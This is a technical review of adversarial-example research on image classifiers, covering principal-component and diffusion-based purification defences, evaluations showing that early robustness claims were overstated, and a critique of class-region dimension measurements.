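Keeping only the top 80 of 784 components raised the L2 perturbation needed to fool this classifier on half of the test digits from 0.16 to 0.95, while accuracy on clean digits fell only from 91.5% to 90.6%. The attack was the best possible for a linear classifier, so a better attack can't undo the gain.

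They also tried a softer version, anti-whitening, which keeps every component but makes the faint ones fainter. For a support vector machine, this amounts to replacing the usual penalty on squared weights with

the sum over components of wᵢ² / Vᵢ^c

where Vᵢ is the variance along component i and c sets the strength. It is the opposite of the whitening that made Tanay and Griffin's classifier so fragile. On a small fully connected network, with a single-step attack limited to an L2 length of 1.5, anti-whitening cut the attack's success rate from 72% to 34%. Keeping only 40 components cut it to 39%, with slightly lower accuracy on clean digits. Making faint directions expensive to use therefore protected the network about as well as deleting them.

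The defence helped networks less than it helped the support vector machine. With 40 components, the perturbations needed to fool the small network were 1.5 to 2.2 times as long, depending on the attack. Fawzi and colleagues' result implies that confining an attacker to 40 of 784 directions would make the perturbations √(784/40), or 4.4, times as long if the gradient were randomly oriented. For the support vector machine with 80 components, the same calculation gives 3.1 times, and the measured increase was 5.9 times. The comparison is rough because retraining changes the classifier, but it suggests that the support vector machine relied on faint components more than expected by chance, and the network less. Bhagoji and colleagues found only a marginal gain for a convolutional network.

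### Detecting adversarial images

In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) made the related claim that adversarial images stand out in the low-variance components. They whitened each image, dividing every component by its usual spread, and measured how much the last entries, which are the low-variance components, varied. They scored the detector by the chance that an adversarial image gets a higher value than a clean one, where guessing would give 50%. It scored 100% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 against single-step attacks, and 100% on MNIST and 92.8% on CIFAR-10 against multi-step attacks.

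On MNIST, every image from the single-step attack was more than ten billion standard deviations from the clean average. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, traced this to the blank border around the digits. The border pixels are almost always zero, and the last 74 components, which consist mostly of those pixels, contain less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance, so whitening turns even a faint grey border pixel into an enormous number. Random noise would have the same effect, so on MNIST the detector shows that an image has been altered, but not that the alteration is adversarial.

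CIFAR-10 images have no blank border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between adversarial and natural images on that dataset. They used a stronger attack than Hendrycks and Gimpel, which may explain part of the disagreement. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations averaged 0.17 in L2 length on their undefended CIFAR-10 network, compared with 0.43 in one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments on a different network.

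The border pixels support one part of the theory. An attack that follows the gradient changes them only if the network's output is sensitive to them, so the network responds to directions in which its training images never vary. But the attack doesn't depend on these directions, because Carlini and Wagner also produced adversarial digits that differed from the originals only in the leading components, and the detector missed them.

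### What the convolutional result means for tilting

Carlini and Wagner tested the principal-component defence on MNIST by retraining a fully connected network with 26 different numbers of components. The most robust version kept 25 components, and fooling it took perturbations nearly three times as long as those needed when all 784 were kept. Even so, it was less robust and less accurate than almost any undefended convolutional network.

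To separate the effect of the projection from that of the architecture, they projected each digit onto the leading components, turned the result back into an image, and trained a convolutional network on these images. The network was no more robust than one trained on the original digits.

This is a problem for the simplest form of the codimension argument. Neighbour-based estimates put the intrinsic dimension of a digit class at 13 or 14, so keeping 25 components cuts the number of normal directions at each digit from about 770 to about 12. If codimension alone made the convolutional network vulnerable, the network should have become much more robust. Either it wasn't relying on the low-variance components, or retraining gave it steeper slopes along the remaining ones.

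The fully connected network may have gained because the projection removes the effect of the initial weights that remain on the blank pixels after training. Convolutional filters have no weights specific to those pixels.

The result is evidence against tilting along directions in which the whole dataset varies little, at least for convolutional networks on MNIST. The boundary could still tilt along directions that differ from image to image. If the manifold is curved, some of the directions normal to it at a given digit can lie within the leading principal components, so a linear projection onto those components doesn't remove them. Removing them requires a nonlinear projection learned from data.

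### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator that learns by trying to fool a second network that distinguishes real images from generated ones. The generator G turns a short list of numbers z into an image. To classify an input x, Defense-GAN searches for the z that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖²

and gives the image G(z) to the classifier instead of x. The search uses 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points.

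On MNIST, the defended classifiers scored between 91.6% and 98.9% against attackers who knew every detail of the defence. Without it, the same classifiers scored between 2% and 33%. Samangouei and colleagues pointed out that the defence's long search makes it hard for an attacker to compute a gradient. That is a reason to distrust the scores, because an attack can fail even when adversarial examples exist.

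Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, searched for adversarial examples among the images that the generator can produce. A perfect projection would leave such an image unchanged, so it would not defend against it. They found one for every digit they tried, at an average L2 distance of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an undefended network. Even a perfect projection would therefore have made the perturbations only 1.46 times as long.

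These examples did not fool the real Defense-GAN, because its imperfect search moved them to other images. A different attack reduced its accuracy to 55%. Athalye and colleagues also re-tested PixelDefend, which uses another kind of generative model to replace each CIFAR-10 image with a more probable one nearby. Its accuracy fell from a claimed 46% to 9%, and adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no extra robustness.

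*The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017, revised 2019) reports an attack that cut Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%, or 5% with the defence's original settings. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) therefore counts Defense-GAN as broken. But the perturbation limit in that test works out to an L2 norm of 4.0, nearly three times the average needed to fool an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner judged that people begin to notice MNIST perturbations at about 3.8. The result therefore shows that Defense-GAN fails against large perturbations, but it may still give some protection against small ones.

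Jalal and colleagues also showed that if an image and its perturbed copy are ε apart, and both are within η of something the generator can produce, their projections are at most 2η + ε apart. The defence therefore fails only if the classifier gives different labels to two generated images that close together. When the researchers trained a classifier against such pairs as well as ordinary attacks, its robust accuracy on MNIST at an L2 limit of 1.5 was 96.26%, compared with 91.88% for the best earlier method.

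### Diffusion purification

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, replaced the search with a diffusion model, in a method called DiffPure. It mixes random noise into the input and then lets the diffusion model remove the noise step by step:

noisy image = √α × input + √(1 − α) × noise

With a smaller α, the noise hides more of the perturbation but also more of the image. With the standard noise schedule, the CIFAR-10 setting adds noise of about 41 steps per coordinate on the 0-to-255 scale, roughly five times the attack limit of 8.

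The noise alone doesn't hide the perturbation, however. The noise's typical component along any one direction is only about 0.16 in L2 length, roughly a tenth of the length of a perturbation that uses the full 8/255 allowance. The defence therefore depends mostly on the denoising model removing the perturbation as something that doesn't belong in a natural image.

Nie and colleagues prove that added noise never makes the distributions of clean and adversarial images easier to tell apart, but this doesn't establish how similar the two distributions are when denoising starts. Their bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean one is always at least the length of the perturbation, so it doesn't guarantee that purification removes any of the perturbation.

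Purification is very effective against attacks that don't account for it. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026), a diffusion-based purifier raised a classifier's accuracy on attacked images from 0% to 65.6%, close to its 69.0% on clean ones. The off-manifold account predicts this, but much simpler methods can have a similar effect. Carlini and Wagner found that averaging each pixel with its neighbours corrected 80% of adversarial digits, although blurring uses no information about the manifold. An attacker who accounted for the blur needed no larger perturbation than before.

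Attacks on the whole system are harder to carry out because the gradient has to pass through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues used an approximation that avoids this. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) computed the gradient more directly, using a shortened version of the process where necessary. They found much lower robust accuracy for DiffPure and for GDMP, a similar purifier. The table gives the first reported robust accuracy of each learned defence and the lowest later figure from the papers above.

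| Defence | Dataset and limit | First reported | Later evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, various | 91.6–98.9% | 3% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46% | 9% |
| GDMP | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.64% | 46.84% |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 78.58% | 79.45% |

For ImageNet at 4/255, Nie and colleagues reported between 41% and 44%, depending on the classifier.

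More recent tests are even stricter. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on a diffusion purifier that took two days on two high-end GPUs. Average accuracy fell to 28.1%, or 19.9% after allowing for images the purified classifier gets wrong without an attack. An earlier attempt in the same paper had failed completely, so a weak attack could easily have made this purifier look robust. *NADD* (2026) warns that the gradient approximation used for DiffPure can overstate robust accuracy, and *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports results from tests that use exact gradients.

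DiffPure's 46.84% is far above the 0% of an ordinary network at the same limit, but well below the 75.28% of the best adversarially trained one. At the smaller L2 limit of 0.5, the stronger evaluation hardly changed the result. DiffPure's 79% accuracy there is a large improvement, since Shamir and colleagues put the average distance to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's boundary at 0.3. Some of DiffPure's robustness may come from randomness rather than from removing normal components. When Nie and colleagues made the denoising deterministic, robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, even in their own weaker evaluation.

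### Why the defences fall short

The later figures are lower than the first ones because the early evaluations were weak, and the drop has no bearing on the theory. The remaining question is why a purified classifier still fails as often as it does under the stronger attacks.

These defences fall short partly because the learned manifold is inexact. DiffPure gets only 89% of clean CIFAR-10 images right, so about 11 of the 53 percentage points it loses under attack are not due to the attack. For Defense-GAN, *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) reports that a classifier with 99.26% accuracy on MNIST test digits scored 97.13% on the generator's output. A generator can also be too flexible. Samangouei and colleagues noticed that accuracy under attack fell if the search ran for too long, because the generator began to reproduce some of the perturbation. These failures don't count against the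 off-manifold account, because a defence that leaves normal components in place is not a test of it.

The projection is also a learned function. An exact projection ignores any small step in a normal direction, but a diffusion model is trained only on natural images with random noise added, which does not determine how it responds to a perturbation chosen by an attacker. An attacker may therefore be able to steer it towards a quite different image with a slight off-manifold change. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that purifiers rarely restore the classifier's original response, and more often smooth or redirect the effect of the perturbation. Diffusion purifiers also make sizeable changes to clean images. If the defence fails because attackers can steer the purifier, the failure supports the off-manifold account, because the defence has only moved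 the unconstrained behaviour from the classifier to the purifier.

Even an exact projection becomes unstable far from a curved manifold. For a circle of radius 1, a point 0.9 inside the circle is 0.1 from the centre, so a small sideways step moves its projection ten times as far. This matters only when perturbations are large compared with the manifold's radius of curvature.

Of these causes, only on-manifold errors would count against the account, or at least against the claim that nearly all vulnerability is off-manifold. The strongest evidence for them is the factor of 1.46 for Defense-GAN. If the classifier's boundary is roughly flat over that distance, about 47% of the gradient's squared length lies along the generator's surface. With Shamir and colleagues' autoencoder, the on-manifold part of MNIST perturbations accounted for only 8% of their effect. The two results came from different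 classifiers and different learned manifolds, and a more flexible generator makes more of the same perturbation count as on-manifold. The 1.46 could therefore reflect either real on-manifold errors or an inexact manifold, and distinguishing them would require checking whether the generated images could really occur.

Stutz and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using synthetic letters, whose manifold is known. Projecting their adversarial examples onto it would have undone almost all of the attacks. But this result assumes a projection restricted to the correct letter and typeface, which a real defence would not know in advance. The attacks were also not designed to get past a projection.

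## The region of input space an image network assigns to one class

Salvatore and colleagues measured how much of the input space a network assigns to a single class. They call the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, such as cat, the network's perceptual manifold for that class. In ordinary networks, this set extended along almost every direction in the input space, whereas natural images of a class extend along only ten or twenty.

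They attribute adversarial examples to this mismatch. If the cat region extends along nearly all the dimensions of the space, any photograph of a dog should be close to an input that the network classifies as a cat with high confidence. I call the set of inputs assigned to one class the class region because it isn't really a manifold.

### Sampling and measuring a class region

Each search for a member of a class region starts from noise, an image whose coordinates are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The search follows the gradient of the log-probability the network gives the chosen class, and clips every coordinate to the range from 0 to 1. It stops once the probability passes a threshold. The search is like an attack aimed at a particular class, except that it doesn't start from a photograph and has no limit on the size of the change. Salvatore and colleagues collected up to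 a million samples per class.

They estimated the dimension of these samples in two ways. One was the two-nearest-neighbour method described earlier, which looks only at the spacing between close samples. The other was the participation ratio, which uses the variances λ₁ to λ_d of the samples along their principal components:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

If the samples vary equally along n directions and not at all along the rest, the ratio is n. Uneven variation lowers it. If each direction has half the variance of the one before, the ratio never exceeds 3, however many directions there are.

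| Samples for one class | Ambient dimension | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Natural CIFAR-10 images | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 |
| Natural ImageNet images | 150,528 | about 20 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 |

The two-nearest-neighbour method gives an estimate of about 24 dimensions for natural CIFAR-10 images and about 150 for the class regions of the most robust networks. Salvatore and colleagues treat the second figure as a lower bound because it was still rising at a million samples.

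They also tested CLIP, a network from OpenAI that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Its regions for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" had a similarly huge dimension, and images sampled from them looked like noise. The region for a string of random letters, used as a control, was just as large.

In a comparison of 18 RobustBench networks on CIFAR-10, the more robust networks had class regions of lower dimension. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the participation ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and every sample looked like noise. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the ratios for horses, dogs and deer were 140, 133 and 80, and a person could recognise the animals in the samples. The trend also held on ImageNet, where samples from the more robust networks began to show textures and parts of objects.

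The recognisable animals are the most persuasive result in the paper. The search has no built-in information about what a dog looks like, so the dog-like structure has to come from the network.

### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to explain why a lower dimension should help. In it, the class region is a filled m-dimensional ellipsoid centred at a random point in the cube of possible images, and the search starts from another random point in the cube. A uniform random number between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12, so the difference between the two points has variance 1/6 in each coordinate. The squared distance from the start to the centre therefore averages d/6, where d is the number of coordinates.

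Of this, (d − m)/6 is perpendicular to the ellipsoid, and the search has to cover all of it. The other m/6 lies along the ellipsoid's own directions, where the search can stop at the surface. If one treats the ellipsoid as a ball whose radius R is the root mean square of its half-axes, the result is

squared distance ≈ (d − m)/6 + [max(0, √(m/6) − R)]²

Dimension affects the distance mostly through the first term. For d = 3,072, that term is 2 when m = 3,060 and 470 when m = 250. If the ellipsoid is wide enough for the second term to vanish, the distance is about 1.4 in the first case and about 22 in the second.

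The measured distances follow the trend the model predicts, but their values differ. For the lowest-dimensional regions, the search covered a squared distance of about 600. The model can't produce that for any m, because the average squared distance to even the centre of the ellipsoid is only 512. Treating a long, thin ellipsoid as a ball understates the distance to its surface, but correcting this would not eliminate the difference.

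Two other reasons are likelier. First, the samples tend to have more extreme pixel values than natural images, so the regions are not centred where the model assumes. If every coordinate of the centre were 0 or 1, its average squared distance from random noise would be 1,024. Second, the search is greedy and may miss closer points in the region. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the squared distance from random noise to a typical photograph is only about 450. If the network classifies even typical photographs of the class with the required confidence, the search went further than it needed to.

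Distance from noise may have little to do with attacks on photographs. For the truck class, Salvatore and colleagues also measured distances from natural images of other classes, which were only slightly shorter than the distances from noise and closely correlated with them. But in the most robust networks the squared distance is still in the hundreds, while an attack limited to 8/255 has a squared length of at most 3. Under attacks that small, these networks still misclassify more than a quarter of test images.

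The distance this search measures, to a confident example of one chosen class, is far greater than the distance to the nearest decision boundary. The correlation between the two distances is useful evidence, but the model doesn't predict how large a perturbation an attacker needs.

### Which dimension matters

The codimension argument concerns d − k, the difference in dimension between the input space and the data manifold, which training a network differently cannot change. Salvatore and colleagues instead use the dimension m of the network's class regions, which differs greatly between networks with the same d trained on the same kind of images. They present m as the more practical target because a training method could in principle reduce it.

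The two codimensions are also supposed to have opposite effects. A high codimension of the data should make a classifier vulnerable, because the labels leave more directions free, while a high codimension of the class region should make it safe, because the region is then far from other inputs. The two ideas are compatible, since the large class regions could result from a network extending each class freely off the data manifold. But Salvatore and colleagues also want to cover on-manifold adversarial examples, so they don't limit the explanation to off-manifold directions.

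On this basis, they claim that a network can't be robust unless the dimension of its class regions matches that of human concepts. Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white images are a counterexample to this as a general claim. The left half of each image is noise, and a linear classifier that responds only to the average brightness of the right half has no adversarial examples. A search from noise would brighten or darken the right half and leave all the other variation alone, so the measured dimension would be about 9,999 out of 10,000. The natural images in each class vary along only 5,000 directions, so the two dimensions would differ by about 5,000 even though no classifier for this problem could be more robust.

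Nearest neighbour classifiers can also be robust, even though their class regions extend without limit in the empty directions. In both cases, robustness depends on where the boundary is relative to the data. It may still be that no network with high-dimensional class regions classifies photographs robustly, but the reason would lie in the properties of photographs and networks rather than in geometry.

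### How much of the starting noise is left

The class region of any of these networks, including the most robust, has all 3,072 dimensions. A network's confidence varies continuously with its input, so if it is above the threshold at one image, it is also above it throughout a small ball around that image, and a ball extends in every direction. The participation ratio therefore measures how evenly the samples spread, not how many dimensions the region has, and it depends on how one collects the samples.

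Here every sample starts as noise with a variance of 1/12 in every direction, and in an ordinary network the search stops almost immediately. If the search moves each image by an L2 distance of 0.5, the samples are still nearly all noise, so the participation ratio stays above 3,000 whatever the shape of the region. The high dimension is then largely a consequence of the short distance.

The reported values are close to what noise alone would give. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, a 2025 paper, notes that the usual estimates of the participation ratio have a substantial bias when the number of samples N is limited. For pure noise the expected estimate is about

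d / (1 + d/N)

With a million samples, this gives 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet. The reported values are about 3,060 and just over 130,000. The two-nearest-neighbour method gives a similar match. By my calculation, a million noise images would score about 470, and the frog region of the network with 43% robust accuracy scored at least 470.

In Salvatore and colleagues' own analysis, the variances of samples from ordinary networks cluster around 0.1 in every direction, close to the 0.083 of the starting noise, and fine and coarse patterns are equally strong, as they are in white noise. They interpret this as a property of the network's region, but the result would be the same if the search had hardly changed the noise. The control with random letters doesn't distinguish these interpretations, because its dimension would be high under either.

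In an online critique of the paper, searches that started instead from images of a single random colour gave a participation ratio of about 3 and a two-nearest-neighbour estimate of about 13. Such images vary along exactly three directions (red, green and blue), so the low ratio may reflect the starting images, as the high one does.

The critic also objects to using natural photographs as the human side of the comparison. People still recognise a cat in a slightly noisy photograph, so the set of images that people would call a cat has full dimension too. When the critic surrounded recognisable objects with strong noise, both estimates for the human set rose to about 250, the participation ratio of the most robust networks.

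A low participation ratio is no safer to interpret than a high one. If the overall brightness of pure noise images varies slightly, with a standard deviation of 0.07, the variance along the brightness direction is about 15, compared with 1/12 in every other direction. The ratio then falls from 3,072 to about 290, even though all the images would still look like static. The two-nearest-neighbour method is less easily distorted in this way, and it also gives a lower figure for robust networks, about 150 against 470 for noise. Together with the recognisable animals, this is good evidence that searches in robust networks do end somewhere different.

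The word "exponential" in the paper's title depends on a further inference from dimension to volume. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, but a set can extend along nearly every direction, come close to nearly every point, and still have little volume. For example, a slab 0.001 thick across the middle of the cube can hold about 0.14% of the cube's volume and be within 0.6 of about 96% of all points. The points in the slab would have a participation ratio of about 3,071. Showing that a network confidently accepts exponentially more images than people do would require estimating the volumes themselves.

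### The trend across networks

None of this makes the trend across the 18 networks an artefact, because the search gives different results for robust and ordinary networks, whatever it measures, and the ranking of the networks stayed the same at every sample size. It is still unclear whether a smaller class region makes a network robust or whether adversarial training produces both the smaller region and the robustness.

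The networks differ in much more than the dimension of their class regions. Most of those near the top of the RobustBench leaderboard trained on tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images, and many are very large. As of April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 was Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network, which trained on 300 million synthetic images and has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The 75.28% in Bunzel's comparison is for a modified version of this network, whose robust accuracy fell to 73.10% under a stronger attack.

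In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues report 74.97% accuracy under the CIFAR-10 leaderboard's standard set of attacks, a result the leaderboard doesn't include. Their network is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. They credit the result to generated training images, a larger model and very long training. Measuring the network's class regions would be a useful test, because most of the top networks on the leaderboard are convolutional.

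The 80% confidence threshold in the ImageNet experiments also affects ordinary and robust networks differently. Ordinary networks often give at least 85% to images they classify correctly, but robust ones give only about 60 to 70%. The "class region" of a robust network therefore leaves out many photographs that the network classifies correctly, and the search has to find an image more typical of the class than a typical photograph. This could make the region look smaller and further away even if the decision boundaries were in the same places. Setting each network's threshold at its usual confidence on correctly classified images would remove this problem.

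Comparing classes within one network would also help, since they share the same weights and training. In the network with 43% robust accuracy, the participation ratios for dogs and frogs differ by more than a factor of two. If dimension is the cause, images of other classes should be harder to turn into dogs than into frogs.

The most direct test would be to train a network to have smaller class regions and see whether it becomes robust. Salvatore and colleagues didn't do this. In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) did something that sounds similar. They trained each hidden layer separately to keep the ratio of between-class to within-class distances near a chosen value. The resulting networks lost accuracy more slowly than ordinarily trained ones under noise and a single-step gradient attack.

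But these clusters are in the hidden layers, not in the input space. A network could make a cluster compact by mapping a huge range of inputs to the same place, which would make the class region larger. Ren and colleagues' main tests also used small greyscale images, and single-step attacks easily overstate robustness. Ren and colleagues agree with Salvatore and colleagues that the cause is geometric, but their results don't support or contradict Salvatore and colleagues' claim about class regions.

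### Other ways to measure class regions

Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) found nearly the opposite trend in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, an earlier study that shares two authors with Salvatore and colleagues' paper. They estimated the dimension of a class region by cutting through the input space at random. Two flat subspaces in general position meet if their dimensions add up to at least d. In a room, for instance, a line and a plane usually meet, but two lines usually don't. So they started from a training image of another class, chose a few random directions, and searched only along those for an input that the network assigned to the target class with 50% confidence. If the search needs n directions to succeed reliably, the region's dimension is about d − n.

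For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the region's dimension came out above 3,000 for every class, so fewer than 72 random directions were enough to reach it. This method doesn't start from noise, so it avoids that problem, but its result still depends on how close the region is. By Fawzi and colleagues' result, an attacker confined to 72 random directions has to go about 6.5 times as far as an unrestricted one. If the unrestricted distance is 0.3, the confined attacker has to go only about 2, which a search with no distance limit would easily reach.

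Fort and colleagues found that class regions had a higher dimension in networks that were wider or had more training data, and a lower dimension in networks trained on random labels. Networks with higher-dimensional regions were also more robust to random noise and to 15 common kinds of image corruption. Fort and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks, so these results don't directly contradict the later paper, but they make it hard to believe that smaller regions are better in general. A large cat region helps where it surrounds photographs of cats but does harm where it comes close to photographs of dogs, and its dimension alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

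Measurements around real photographs avoid much of this ambiguity. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* describes a search for the shortest adversarial perturbation of a test image, then the shortest one perpendicular to the first, and so on up to 50. On CIFAR-10, the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one perturbation to the next. Even the fiftieth perturbation was imperceptible for an ordinary network, but for an adversarially trained one the perturbations became visible at about the twentieth.

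A single flat boundary could not produce this result, because once the search had excluded the direction perpendicular to it, every remaining direction would run parallel to it. Even nine flat boundaries, one for each of the other classes, would account for only nine directions. The boundary must therefore bend around the image, and the researchers found that it curves more within these adversarial subspaces than within random ones. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and flattened it. Training method mattered much more than architecture or test accuracy, which supports Salvatore and colleagues' view that training can change the relevant geometry.

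The ambient dimension may also matter. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, attacked networks trained on the same photographs at several resolutions. At higher resolutions, the attacks needed a smaller average change per pixel, including in networks designed to be robust. Forcing a particular wrong label took only a slightly larger change than forcing any wrong label, and this difference also shrank as the resolution rose. We would expect this if every class region came close to every image.

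Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes occupy a share of the input space that shrinks exponentially as resolution rises. This counts against some older proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable in high dimensions, because those proofs rely on the assumption that each class spreads fairly evenly over the space. A robust classifier could therefore exist in principle. They did not establish whether attacks get easier because of the geometry of images in high dimensions or because of how networks are built. The extra detail in sharper photographs is a third possible cause, as it was in Haldar and colleagues' experiment with dogs and churches.
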